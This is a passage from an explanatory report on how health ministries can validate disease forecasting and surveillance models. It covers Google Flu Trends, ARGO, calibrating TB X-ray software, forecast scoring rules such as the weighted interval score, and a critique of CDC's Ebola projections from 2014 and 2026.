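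The choice of reference data probably lowered the scores too. The test used confirmed influenza, but Google had fitted the American model to doctor visits for influenza-like illness, defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat, which many viruses cause. A ministry ordering influenza antivirals needs to know about influenza itself, though, so the stricter test was the relevant one for that decision.

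In Argentina, Orellano, Reynoso and colleagues, two of whom worked in the health ministry's epidemiology department, compared Google's estimates with the ministry's counts of influenza-like illness. The correlation was 0.943, higher than any country's correlation with laboratory results in the eight-country study. Yet Google's estimate of the highest weekly incidence was nearly twice the true figure. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If the real counts are 100, 200 and 400 and a model gives 200, 400 and 800, the correlation is exactly 1. A hospital director who planned beds from that model would prepare twice as many as needed.

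Neither check required Google's code, because Google published its weekly estimates and anyone with a reference series could test them. Argentina's ministry staff had a reference series in house, and the eight-country team used the public FluNet database. A ministry that receives a commercial operator's alerts by email may have no archive of past alerts to test unless it saves them.

### A model that refits itself every week

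Two years after the eight-country evaluation, Clemente, Lu and Santillana (2019), in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, tested a different method, ARGO ("autoregression with Google search"), in the same countries. Google's model estimated flu from searches alone, but ARGO also uses the country's recent flu counts and recalculates the weight of each input every week.

To produce its estimate for the current week, the model adds a constant, a weighted sum of past weeks' counts, and a weighted sum of this week's search volumes for flu-related terms. Each week, a computer resets the weights using the latest 104 weeks of data. It chooses the weights that would have given the smallest errors over that period, with a penalty for large weights. The penalty guards against overfitting, a real risk here because the team had 96 Portuguese search terms for Brazil and only 104 weeks of data to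 learn from.

Suppose a television report doubles searches for "gripe", the Spanish word for flu, while the number of sick people stays the same. The next estimate will be too high. Once the ministry's count for that week arrives, the next refit gives the term slightly less weight, and less again if the mismatch continues. The correction takes at least as long as the ministry takes to report, and it is gradual because each new week is only one of the 104 used in the refit. If the ministry stops reporting, the correction stops too. In Uruguay, where FluNet was missing many weeks, the method did worse.

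The team's baseline was a model with no search data, fitted separately for each country to the previous 52 weeks of flu counts. This was a good baseline because a health ministry could run such a model without Google or a foreign university. The comparison covers January 2012 to December 2016, and each estimate used only earlier weeks' counts.

| Country | Typical error, baseline | Typical error, ARGO | Reduction |
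|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 155 | 104 | 33% |
| Mexico | 243 | 184 | 24% |
| Peru | 48 | 40 | 16% |
| Chile | 131 | 119 | 9% |

The errors are in specimens per week. ARGO also improved on the baseline in Argentina and Paraguay, by less convincing margins, but not in Bolivia or Uruguay. It had a higher correlation than Google Flu Trends in every country for the years when both existed.

With no search data, the baseline reached correlations of 0.86 in Mexico, 0.84 in Peru and 0.89 in Brazil. A ministry can get a correlation of 0.86 for a seasonal disease from its own past counts, so an operator who reports that figure has not shown that its model improves on them. ARGO reached 0.92 in Mexico, and a ministry should weigh that improvement of 0.06 against the drawbacks of depending on an outside system.

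ARGO's gains over the baseline were smaller in timing than in the error table. Of the 39 seasonal peaks across the eight countries, ARGO placed 10 in the correct week, 5 too early and 24 too late, while the baseline placed 7 correctly, 2 too early and 30 too late. ARGO did better at the start of epidemics, dating 11 of 39 exactly right and 12 early, against 8 and 8 for the baseline. Detecting a start early is useful if it isn't too early, but if ARGO dated an epidemic two weeks before it began, a ministry could have opened flu wards before there were patients for them.

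Clemente and colleagues used the number of specimens that laboratories processed as their reference, which differed from the one in the 2017 evaluation. They reasoned that people search when they suspect flu, whatever a test later shows, and that specimen counts help clinics prepare for patients. They acknowledged that these counts measure suspected illness and that future studies should also use the share of positive tests. The counts also depend on how many swabs clinics have, so they can rise with no change in disease.

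The team tested the model retrospectively, on past years, and fitted each estimate without data from later weeks. But the team's main text includes no mention of an archive of FluNet counts as first published, so the inputs may have included later corrections. The team also designed the method after seeing how Google's had failed. A live service would have depended on Google Correlate, a tool for finding search terms that track a given series. The team called the tool critical to its results, but Google shut it down in December 2019, the year the study appeared.

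### Using the counts as they stood on the day

Health ministries usually revise their counts upwards for several weeks as late reports arrive. A test that uses the corrected counts as inputs gives the model information that nobody had on the day of the prediction.

Suppose a ministry has a final count of 80 cases for the week before last and a first count of 60 for last week, which late reports will raise to 100. Cases are rising, but the counts available now show a fall. A simple model that extends the latest trend would forecast 40 cases for this week. If an evaluator runs the same model a year later on the corrected counts, it forecasts 120. If 120 cases did occur, the evaluator would record a perfect forecast, even though officials would have received a forecast of 40 at the time.

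The evaluator should therefore give both the model and the baseline the counts available on the day of the forecast, and score them against the settled counts. In the example, a "same as last week" baseline would have predicted 60 from the early count and 100 from the settled one. A model given early counts can therefore look worse than a baseline given settled ones, even when the model would have helped.

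This kind of comparison made Google Flu Trends look worse in the United States. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) instead compared its errors with those of the partial counts that officials had in real time, and concluded that forecasting systems should include search-based nowcasts. Search volumes are complete within days, but this advantage, one of their main ones, disappears when they are compared with counts corrected later. For the same reason, corrected data in the ARGO study may have helped the count-only baseline more than ARGO, so ARGO's true advantage may have been larger than reported.

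Testing a model on early counts requires saved copies of them. For *Forecasting a Moving Target*, Chakraborty, Khadivi and colleagues downloaded weekly counts of influenza-like illness in 15 Latin American countries every day from January to August 2013. The counts came from the website of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, and the researchers stored each copy with its date. For each Wednesday, they gave the models only the data that had been public by that day and predicted two weeks past the latest published count. They scored the predictions against counts downloaded on 1 September or 1 October 2013 (the paper gives both dates). Because counts were often published several weeks late, some predictions were nowcasts, meaning they were for weeks that had already passed.

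The team also tried to correct the early counts before using them. They used past revisions to estimate how much a count usually changed, given the number of weeks since publication and the number of samples behind it, with separate estimates for low, middle and high season. Across the 15 countries, the correction raised the average accuracy score from 2.95 to 3.00 on a scale where 4 is best. A score of 3 seems to correspond to an average error of about a quarter. Paraguay gained most, from 2.81 to 3.08, and Mexico rose from 3.00 to 3.13. Colombia's score fell slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues suggested correcting only in countries with noisy revisions, which is sensible, but a ministry has to know its own revision history to tell whether its country is one of them.

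The team called the study prospective, and it is much closer to live use than a test on corrected data. It still allowed some hindsight, because the team compared many combinations of models and data sources on the same few months, so the best combination came out ahead partly by luck. The data sources were weather, news reports from HealthMap, Twitter posts, search volumes and Google Flu Trends. Weather contributed most. Removing it from the combined model lowered the average score from 3.00 to 2.69, while removing Google Flu Trends lowered it to 2.96. For Mexico the team also tried the availability of restaurant tables, on the theory that sick people stay at home, but adding it made the combined model very slightly worse.

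The study reports no score for a model that used past counts alone. It can therefore show that weather data helped more than Twitter, but not that the full system beat a forecast that simply repeated last week's count. An American university kept the daily copies of 15 countries' changing counts in a database, under a contract with a US intelligence research agency. A ministry that had not saved its own early counts would have had to ask for them.

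### One country, many results

A model that is accurate on average across a country can still fail in some provinces. *Evaluation of Internet-Based Dengue Query Data* (Gluskin, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) tested Google Dengue Trends, a sister service of the flu model, state by state in Mexico. The service did worse in states with little dengue and a climate that does not suit the disease. The paper suggests that searches there may reflect travellers who caught dengue elsewhere. Only about 36% of people had internet access on average, but differences in access did not seem to affect accuracy.

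The result on internet access is surprising because many people expected search data to fail wherever few people are online. The model needs the number of searches to rise and fall with the disease, and searches by a minority of the population can do this if illness in that group follows the same course as in everyone else. The model could still fail in remote districts, because a state average mostly reflects its towns.

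*Advances in using Internet searches to track dengue* (2016) tests the dengue version of *ARGO* in Mexico, Brazil, Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan. The model combines official case counts with Internet searches about dengue to estimate activity a month before official reports. It beat the existing methods in four of the five but lost in Taiwan, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Using Google to Gauge Dengue Disease Activity*. The method does best where dengue causes many cases every year and returns with the seasons, whereas Taiwan has had irregular outbreaks.

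As with flu, search-based models do worst where outbreaks are irregular and a warning would be most useful. They do best where the disease is regular enough that a ministry can already predict it fairly well from the calendar. An average over a whole country or continent will mostly reflect these regular places, because they supply most of the cases. *Google Health Trends performance reflecting dengue incidence for the Brazilian states* compares 19 dengue-related search terms with weekly incidence from 2011 to 2016 and likewise recommends evaluating such data at a scale smaller than a country.

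A ministry should ask for results by district, or at least by type of district, and for the number of outbreaks behind each result. A model that predicted the only outbreak in a district during the test has a perfect record there, but one outbreak is very little evidence that it works.

### Why tuberculosis software needs a local cut-off

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis has been calibrated locally for longer than outbreak models have. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the health worker sends people who score above a cut-off for a sputum test, often on the same kind of Xpert machine that Bunia's laboratory used for Ebola. A lower cut-off misses fewer patients but uses more test cartridges. WHO has recommended the software since 2021 for people aged 15 and over and lets each country's programme choose the cut-off.

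The same cut-off performs differently between countries partly because tuberculosis leaves lung scars. Suppose that at one cut-off the software flags 80% of healthy people with old scars and 10% of healthy people without them. In a district where 2% of healthy adults have scars, it wrongly flags about 11% of healthy adults. In a former mining area where 20% have scars, it wrongly flags 24%, so the programme needs more than twice as many cartridges to test healthy people. HIV can have the opposite effect, because tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV often looks less typical on an X-ray and gets a lower score. Different X-ray machines and new software versions can also change the scores.

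The share of people who have the disease matters even if the software behaves identically everywhere. If a cut-off flags 90% of people with tuberculosis and 30% of those without it, a smaller share of the people it flags will have tuberculosis where the disease is rarer.

| Setting | People screened | With tuberculosis | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Tests per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
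| Clinic for people with a cough | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 270 | 4 |
| Village screening | 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 298.5 | 67 |

A programme that used the clinic's cut-off for village screening could run out of cartridges in a week, even though the software was working as the manufacturer described.

To calibrate a model locally, a programme gives a sample of people both an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever score the model gives their X-ray. It then tabulates, for each possible cut-off, the share of patients found and the number of laboratory tests needed. It can choose the highest cut-off at which it still finds, say, 90% of patients, or the lowest one that its budget for test cartridges allows.

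Everyone in the sample needs the laboratory test. If the programme tests only people who score above the cut-off, it will learn how many alarms were false but not how many patients the software missed. Likewise, a ministry that investigates only the districts an outbreak model has flagged won't learn how many outbreaks the model missed.

The number of people a programme must test to calibrate a model depends on how common the disease is. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 35 confirmed patients. Finding that many means testing about 350 people in the clinic above, but 7,000 in the villages. Programmes with little money can calibrate on clinic patients and adjust for village screening, though patients found in villages are often at an earlier stage and harder to detect.

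Hswen, Naslund and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Y*, included this software among six cases in a review of health AI. They noted that developers have run validation studies in both rich and poor countries, but most of the technical expertise is in rich ones and adaptation to local conditions remains limited. In a study of CAD4TB, one of these products, fuel restrictions during unrest stopped the generators that powered the X-ray machine, a problem that a test on stored images would not have revealed. In another of the six cases, a team from Makerere University and the Uganda Cancer Institute trained cervical cancer software on images of Ugandan women from four different settings, which should reduce the calibration still needed, at least in Uganda.

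Few ministries have the records to do as much for every imported tool. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (2026), a policy paper whose authors include staff of WHO's office for the Americas and Brazil's health ministry, states that health systems in the region often use imported AI tools without systematic local calibration. It recommends that health institutions, regulators and the organisations that introduce the tools validate them locally. It does not assign this work to developers, although they know best which settings changed between versions, and it does not specify who would pay.

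Outbreak models are harder to calibrate than X-ray software because a programme can test several hundred people in a month, while a district may have one cholera outbreak in five years. A ministry therefore usually has to set one threshold for a group of similar districts and accept that it will fit some of them badly.

### A validation sequence for a ministry with little money

A ministry can do most of this validation without access to the model's code. It needs the operator's outputs, its own case counts, and some of an epidemiologist's and a data manager's time. The steps below, taken in order, would work for a weekly dengue forecast or for outbreak alerts.

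In a silent run, the operator sends the model's outputs as it would in normal use, and the ministry saves them with the date of receipt but does not act on them. In Laos, where the dengue forecast runs on Tuesdays, the ministry would store Tuesday's output and not send it to the provinces. Acting on alerts would bias the test, because extra surveillance in a flagged district finds more cases, which makes the alert look right, while a quick response may prevent the outbreak and make the alert look wrong.

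Diseases such as Ebola need an exception, because ignoring a warning could lead to deaths. One named officer should see those alerts and handle them like any other rumour, and the log should record that someone followed them up.

How long the test must run depends on how many events occur. A year gives 52 weekly dengue forecasts, enough for a first judgement. But a country with 100 districts and one outbreak per district every five years would have only about 20 outbreaks a year. If the model detected 14 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. A second year of data would improve that estimate more than a more sophisticated analysis would.

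The operator may update the model during the test, so the ministry should ask for a version number with each output and notice of any change. Scores from before and after a major change belong to different models. A method like ARGO changes its weights weekly by design, so its refitting procedure should stay fixed instead.

To compare the model with simple baselines, the data manager adds two columns to the same spreadsheet: last week's count and the average for the same week in the previous few years. Both should use only the data available on the day of the forecast. A warning model needs its own baseline, such as an alert whenever cases exceed a fixed multiple of the seasonal average. The ministry should choose the baseline itself, because a weak one makes the operator's model look better. If a new model doesn't predict cases better than last week's count in a province, the province can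 use last week's count, which is free and will still be available when the operator's grant ends.

An operator often sets one alert threshold for all its customers, but the ministry can choose its own based on how many alerts its field teams can investigate. If the teams in a region can investigate four a month, the data manager finds the threshold that would have produced about four a month during silent running and counts the outbreaks it would have missed. That count will be too optimistic because the manager chose the threshold using the same data. Choosing the threshold on the first year of data and checking it on the second avoids this. To estimate misses, the ministry also needs to look for outbreaks in some districts that the model did not flag, ideally a few picked at random each month.

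Before anyone compares the model's outputs with the case counts, the ministry writes down which results would lead it to adopt the model, extend the test or decline. For a dengue forecast, it might decide to adopt the model in provinces where the average error over 52 weeks is at least 10% smaller than the error from using last week's count as the forecast, and to extend the test where the difference is smaller. Under that rule, ARGO's margin over the count-only baseline would have been enough in Brazil, Mexico and Peru, but Chile, where the margin was 9%, would have needed another year of testing.

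The rule also has to cover cases that people would otherwise argue about later, such as weeks when the model produced no output, weeks when the ministry published no count, and alerts that nobody resolved. The score should be calculated twice, once counting unresolved alerts as right and once counting them as wrong. Sending a dated copy of the rule to the operator and the funder before the test starts makes it harder for anyone to change it once the results are in, including the ministry, which may have a donor waiting for a launch date.

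## Scoring forecasts and judging conditional projections

Average error is enough to compare dengue forecasts that give one number per week. Many forecasts also give a range, such as an 80% interval, which should contain the actual count four times out of five. A hospital director deciding how many beds to hold in reserve needs the top of that range more than the middle number. Ministries can score ranges with simple arithmetic. Scenario projections are harder to check because they apply only under a stated condition.

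### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A forecast is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. For interval forecasts, coverage measures calibration as the share of intervals that contained the actual count. If an operator issues an 80% interval every week for 50 weeks, about 40 of them should contain the count. Chance could easily move that to 35 or 45, but a result of 25 would mean that the intervals are far too narrow.

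Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. An operator could publish a range of zero to one billion cases in four weeks out of five and an absurdly narrow range in the fifth, and its coverage would be almost exactly 80%. An evaluator also needs to measure sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not the outcomes, so a very sharp forecast can be wrong every week.

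*EpiFlow* (2026), which tests forecasts that use wastewater data, calculates coverage for a single date as the share of places whose prediction interval contained the observed count. A ministry could do this with its provinces and get a figure after one week instead of a year. But provinces often share an epidemic. If dengue rises everywhere at once, most intervals will miss, and coverage could be 95% one week and 20% the next.

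Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, scored the weekly forecasts they had published during the West African Ebola epidemic. They focused on Western Area, Sierra Leone, where their model had informed hospital bed planning. For each forecast, they found the percentile at which the actual count fell. A calibrated model's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the percentiles cluster at both ends, the forecast ranges are too narrow, and if they cluster near zero, the forecasts are too high.

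The forecasts were well calibrated one or two weeks ahead and became less reliable after that. The best version of the model was better calibrated than three simple alternatives, one of which assumed that weekly cases would stay the same. The team tried many versions, so the best one probably did well partly by chance, although they report that its advantage would have been visible from early in the outbreak.

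### The interval score

The interval score combines sharpness and calibration in one number, and lower is better. For an interval from l to u and an actual count y, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as:

Interval score = (u − l), plus (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or plus (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

Here α is the chance that the count falls outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each case by which the count falls outside it adds 10 penalty points. Suppose one operator forecasts 100 to 200 cases and another forecasts 50 to 300.

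| 80% interval | Width | Penalty if 260 cases occur | Score at 260 cases | Score at 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 10 × 60 = 600 | 700 | 100 |
| 50 to 300 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The wide forecast scores much better when 260 cases occur, and the narrow one scores better when 150 do. If the narrow forecast missed by 60 cases in one week out of five and was right in the others, its average score would be 220, which is still better than the wide forecast's. If it missed by that much in one week out of three, its average score would be 300, which is worse.

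The penalty is set so that an operator gets the best expected score by reporting its honest opinion. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Raising the top of an 80% interval by one case adds one point to the score every week and removes ten points in each week when the count is above the top, so it helps only if the count has more than a 10% chance of being higher. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side, which is an honest 80% interval.

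### The weighted interval score

Operators often publish several intervals along with a median, the value that the count is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The weighted interval score combines them all. With K intervals and a median m, Bracher and colleagues define it as:

Weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score) over all K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

Suppose both operators in the example gave a median of 150. If 260 cases occur, each median is off by 110, so average error is the same for both forecasts. With one interval each, the narrow forecast scores (55 + 70) ÷ 1.5, or about 83, and the wide one scores (55 + 25) ÷ 1.5, or about 53.

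The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for the United States, asked for 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11, and *EpiFlow* calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. The score is measured in cases and equals the absolute error when a forecast gives only one number. It is the sum of three parts: the width of the intervals, the penalty for forecasting too many cases and the penalty for forecasting too few. A ministry worried about running out of beds could focus mainly on the last part.

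Earlier influenza and dengue challenges used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If that probability is zero, the score is minus infinity. The organisers of FluSight, the US CDC's flu forecasting challenge, prevented this by cutting the score off at −10, but the score was then no longer proper.

The two scores can also disagree about which forecast is better. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, one forecast centres on 60 cases, a slightly narrower one centres on 80, and 190 cases occur. The logarithmic score ranks the first forecast higher because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher because its range was closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the weighted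 interval score gives the more sensible ranking for this purpose.

Scores measured in cases are hard to compare between places, because a score of 80 is poor in a district with 100 cases but excellent in a province with 10,000. Dividing each operator's score by the baseline's score in the same province removes most of this difficulty. The baseline also needs a range, which a data manager can make by adding the 10th and 90th percentiles of past week-to-week changes to last week's count.

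### Forecasts and scenario projections

An evaluator can score a forecast for 22 August once the count for that day is reliable. A scenario projection gives a result that depends on a condition, so the evaluator has to know whether the condition held before comparing the result with the count. If it did, the evaluator can score the projection like a forecast. If it didn't, the operator can rerun the original model with the conditions that did occur, but only if somebody measured them and the operator kept the code.

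The condition in a conditional projection has to be something that people can measure separately from the number of cases. A ministry could check "if 70% of patients are in isolation within two days of falling ill" using treatment records and an estimate of the patients it has missed. "If the response is strong" can fit any outcome, because people will judge the strength of the response by whether cases rise or fall.

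Jason Asher, who heads CDC's forecasting centre, told reporters in June 2026 that "a scenario is not a forecast" but a planning tool (CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026)). That is a fair description, but if nobody records the condition a scenario assumes, the model's operator can take credit when the result is close and blame the condition when it is not.

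### The 1.4 million cases of 2014

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues divided patients into three groups in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, CDC's 2014 projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone. The groups were patients in treatment units or hospitals, those at home or in the community with precautions that reduced transmission, and those at home with no effective isolation. Each group infected others at a different rate. With no further intervention and no change in behaviour, the model projected about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015.

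The team then multiplied this by 2.5 to correct for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million. It derived the factor by comparing the model's prediction of how many beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August with experts' estimates of how many were in use. The team warned that the factor might not account for patients whom full treatment units had turned away and could change over time.

The model did well at short range. Using data up to late August, it overestimated Liberia's count for 9 September by about 9% and underestimated Sierra Leone's for 13 September by about 7%. But over five months, a small error in the growth rate produces a very large error in the projected count. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August. If that number had doubled every 20 days, it would have reached about 400,000 by 20 January, but only about 150,000 if it had doubled every 25 days.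 Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate.

The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases, including those in Guinea, but that total can't be used to score the projection of 1.4 million, because the projection's condition did not hold. The same report included another scenario, whose condition might have been met. In that scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in safer conditions at home by late December.

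CDC's defence of the model rests mainly on that scenario. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, quote an assessment that the model's predictions closely matched the course of the epidemic after effective intervention. Tom Frieden, who led CDC in 2014, called the model "remarkably accurate" in 2026. He said that cases fell as fast as they had risen once 70% of patients were safely treated and 70% of the dead were safely buried (Advisory Board, *CDC*, 2026).

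The defence needs a measurement of whether 70% of patients were isolated. The CDC team's 2016 review cites an estimate for Liberia between 23 September and 31 October 2014 of about 55%, with 20% of patients in treatment units and 35% in community settings that reduced transmission. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) reports that cases across the region peaked around the start of October. If both figures are right, the epidemic probably started to shrink before 70% of patients were isolated, so either the model's threshold was too high or something else was also reducing transmission. The decline came later in some places. Funk and colleagues estimated that each patient in Western Area was still infecting more than one other person in early November.

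Critics argued that the high Ebola projections of 2014 failed partly because of their methods, and one told Akst (*The Scientist*, 2015) that the successful intervention was not the only reason. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no extra response had overestimated future cases. This doesn't settle whether the methods were at fault, because the response grew after those models were built. Models with a built-in limit on growth had errors 90% smaller, but such a limit would have helped whatever caused the slowdown.

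Chowell and colleagues offer stronger evidence against the methods. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. Four earlier outbreaks in Congo and Uganda also slowed within a few rounds of infection. One reason is that people become more careful when neighbours fall ill, which CDC's condition of unchanged behaviour excluded. Another is that most people caught Ebola from family members, and a household soon runs out of people to infect. Household transmission would have slowed growth even if nobody had changed their behaviour, so the failure to project a slowdown was partly a fault in the model.

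Many models also gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warned that common practices could produce large errors along with ranges too narrow to reveal them. One such practice is fitting a model to the running total of cases instead of to each week's new cases. Each running total includes all the earlier ones, so ten totals provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. Chretien and colleagues found that estimates of how many people each patient infects had ranges about 85% narrower when modellers used running totals.

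### The June 2026 projection for Congo

Three weeks after Congo declared its BVD epidemic, CDC published a new set of scenarios in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a branching process, a simulation that starts with one infected person and has each patient infect a random number of others. The basic reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects at the start, when nobody is immune or isolated. Its median in the main analysis was 2.51.

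Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May, but the true number was unknown, so the team assumed 50, 100 or 200. For each number, it ran simulations until 500 had reached that many deaths by 24 May and had a first death by 24 April. From 24 May, a fixed share of patients in each simulation went into isolation, on average two days after symptoms began, and infected nobody after that. The simulations ran to 22 August.

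| Share of patients isolated | Assumed deaths by 24 May | Projection for 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 65% chance of 20,000 or more cases |
| 20% | 100 | 76% chance of 20,000 or more cases |
| 50% | 50 | 17% chance of 20,000 or more cases |
| 70% | 50 | 94% chance of fewer than 10,000 cases |
| 70% | 200 | 58% chance of fewer than 10,000 cases |

CDC's summary and press briefing featured the results for 50 deaths, which gave a 94% chance of a smaller outbreak if 70% of patients were isolated. With 200 deaths, the chance was little better than even, so a reader who remembered only the 94% might wrongly think that isolating 70% of patients would almost guarantee a smaller outbreak. The choice of 50 was optimistic if many deaths had gone unrecorded.

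The European agency ECDC objected that the model's basic reproduction number (R) of 2.51 was high compared with the estimate from Congo's 2012 outbreak, 1.37 with a range of 0.85 to 2.02. The difference has a large effect on how much isolation the response needs. If isolation were immediate and perfect, an epidemic would shrink once the isolated share of patients exceeded 1 − 1/R, which is 60% when R is 2.51 and 27% when R is 1.37. ECDC also noted that the model left out changes in behaviour and concluded that it might overestimate infections.

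A reproduction number of 2.51 was possible, though, since Epiforecasts' estimates for the 2026 epidemic ran from 1.29 to 3.06. But CDC's data did little to test it. Mooring and colleagues report that the reproduction numbers in the simulations that matched the deaths were nearly identical to those they had put in. With 50 deaths and 70% isolation, 20% of simulations with an above-median reproduction number reached 2,000 deaths, while none with a below-median number did. The projection for a given level of isolation therefore depended heavily on an assumption taken from earlier outbreaks.

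Outside experts mostly accepted the warning but were wary of the figures. Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University said the outbreak was on a dangerous course but that she "wouldn't read too much into the specific numbers", according to WFTV. Justin Lessler of the University of North Carolina told reporters that local efforts could make a difference but that outbreaks of the projected size were "completely possible" (Advisory Board).

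### What happened by 22 August

WHO reported 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths as of 26 August, four days after the projection's end date. Counting confirmed cases alone, the total was below 10,000. The projected chance of this was 94% with 70% isolation and 15% with 20% isolation. An official could conclude that the response had isolated most patients and that the model was right.

That conclusion would probably be wrong. The projection covers all cases, reported or not, and the August estimate of that total was 10,000 to 15,000. The death toll is also evidence against 70% isolation. At that level, only 10% of simulations that assumed 50 deaths reached 2,000 deaths by 22 August, and 27% of those that assumed 100 did. Four days later, confirmed deaths alone were well above 2,000, and the true toll was higher.

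At CDC's briefing on 5 June, Satish Pillai, who led the agency's Ebola response, said the share of patients in isolation was unclear but seemed to be at the lower end of the scenarios. Africa CDC estimated in August that surveillance was finding only 30 to 40% of cases, which gives a rough upper limit on that share, since a treatment team can't isolate patients it doesn't know about. If the share was between 20% and 40%, an outbreak of 10,000 to 15,000 infections is unsurprising under CDC's model. The same is true under a model with a lower reproduction number and less isolation, so the outcome can't show whether ECDC's objection was right.

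To check the projection properly, the ministry would have needed the date each patient's symptoms began, the date of isolation and an independent estimate of missed cases. WHO put weekly contact follow-up at 79 to 84% in the eight weeks to early December, against a target of 95%, but this rate covers only people whom tracers have already listed, so it does not measure missed cases.

One part of CDC's warning proved correct. Mooring and colleagues wrote that with little isolation, the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months. The previous second largest, in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020, had about 3,400 cases. By late August, the 2026 epidemic had passed that number in confirmed cases alone.

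### Scenarios without a separate condition

A preprint posted in August 2026 gave lower projections. It used the situation reports that Congo's public health institute had published between 14 May and 14 July, by which time the country had 2,073 confirmed cases. It projected confirmed cases for the six months after 14 July under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Method | 14 August | 14 October | 14 January 2027 |
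|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment | Logistic curve | 2,535 | 2,623 | 2,624 |
| Continued slowing | Gompertz curve | 3,031 | 3,787 | 3,942 |
| Recent pace continues | 47.6 new cases a day | 3,502 | 6,361 | 10,839 |

Congo had 5,105 confirmed cases on 20 August, two days after the preprint appeared, which already exceeded the six-month totals in two of the three scenarios. By 2 December it had 12,550, more than the highest scenario projected for mid-January. Under-reporting can't explain the gap, because these were all confirmed cases. New cases averaged about 74 a day after 14 July, rather than 47.6, although part of the rise came from officials merging provincial databases.

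Logistic and Gompertz curves both rise and then flatten towards a ceiling estimated from the counts so far. The preprint's main evidence for a slowdown was that the doubling time of confirmed cases had lengthened from 8.9 days in early June to 25.1 days in early July. But the doubling time of a running total also lengthens when the number of new cases per day stays constant. If 50 new cases appear every day, a total of 500 takes 10 days to double and a total of 2,000 takes 40.

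The preprint presented its results as conditional planning scenarios, but two of the three conditions were shapes of a curve and the third was the number of new cases. The only way to tell whether "rapid containment" had happened was to look at the case counts, which were also the result. CDC's condition, the share of patients in isolation, at least referred to something that treatment teams do.

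A test in the preprint did show a warning sign. In a rolling-origin test, the evaluator fits the model to the data up to an earlier date, compares its forecast with a count that is now known, and repeats the process from later dates. The preprint tested the Gompertz curve this way at situation reports 39, 44, 50 and 55, each time projecting the count in report 61, from 14 July.

All four projections were too low. The one from report 39, about three weeks ahead, fell short by 27%, and the one from report 55, about six days ahead, fell short by 5.7%. Errors that all go in the same direction suggest a fault in the model, because chance errors would go in both directions. But the four tests overlap and share a target date, so they are weaker evidence than tests on four separate outbreaks would be.

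The 95% range for the Gompertz scenario six months ahead was 3,519 to 4,668, or 11% below to 18% above the central figure. The model had already been wrong by 27% at three weeks. The range was narrow because the calculation assumed that the epidemic would follow a Gompertz curve and allowed only for scatter around it. The preprint said that neither the containment scenario nor the slowing one should count as an upper limit, but a ministry that read only the table might have planned for fewer than 4,000 cases.

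Rolling-origin tests cost almost nothing and need only the operator's code and dated counts. A ministry can ask for one with every projection and compare the test errors with the projection's stated range. If the errors three weeks ahead are larger than the stated uncertainty six months ahead, the range is too narrow.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction is self-defeating when people act on it and so prevent what it predicted. If a ministry reads that a province will have 10,000 cholera cases and repairs the wells in time, the province may have 500. The prediction then looks wrong, although it may have been correct about what would have happened without the repairs.

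Meltzer, of the CDC, told Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* that the model behind the 2014 projection of 1.4 million cases assumed nothing would change, and that "we needed them to know that we could see millions of people infected". Aid for the response grew from about $155 million in mid-September 2014 to about $2.2 billion by March 2015. Chowell and colleagues think the high early estimates probably catalyzed the international response. Funk and colleagues call the projection a gross overestimate but note that others later described it as a "call to arms".

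It is unclear how much of the increase in aid came from the projection. The 2014 report mentions commitments that the US government and international organisations had recently announced, so the published version cannot have prompted those, though officials may have seen earlier drafts. The CDC team's 2016 review says that leaders recommended more aid because of the model and other factors, including a United Nations assessment of needs. If cases peaked around the start of October, within weeks of publication, much of the new aid arrived too late to have started the decline, though it may have sped it up.

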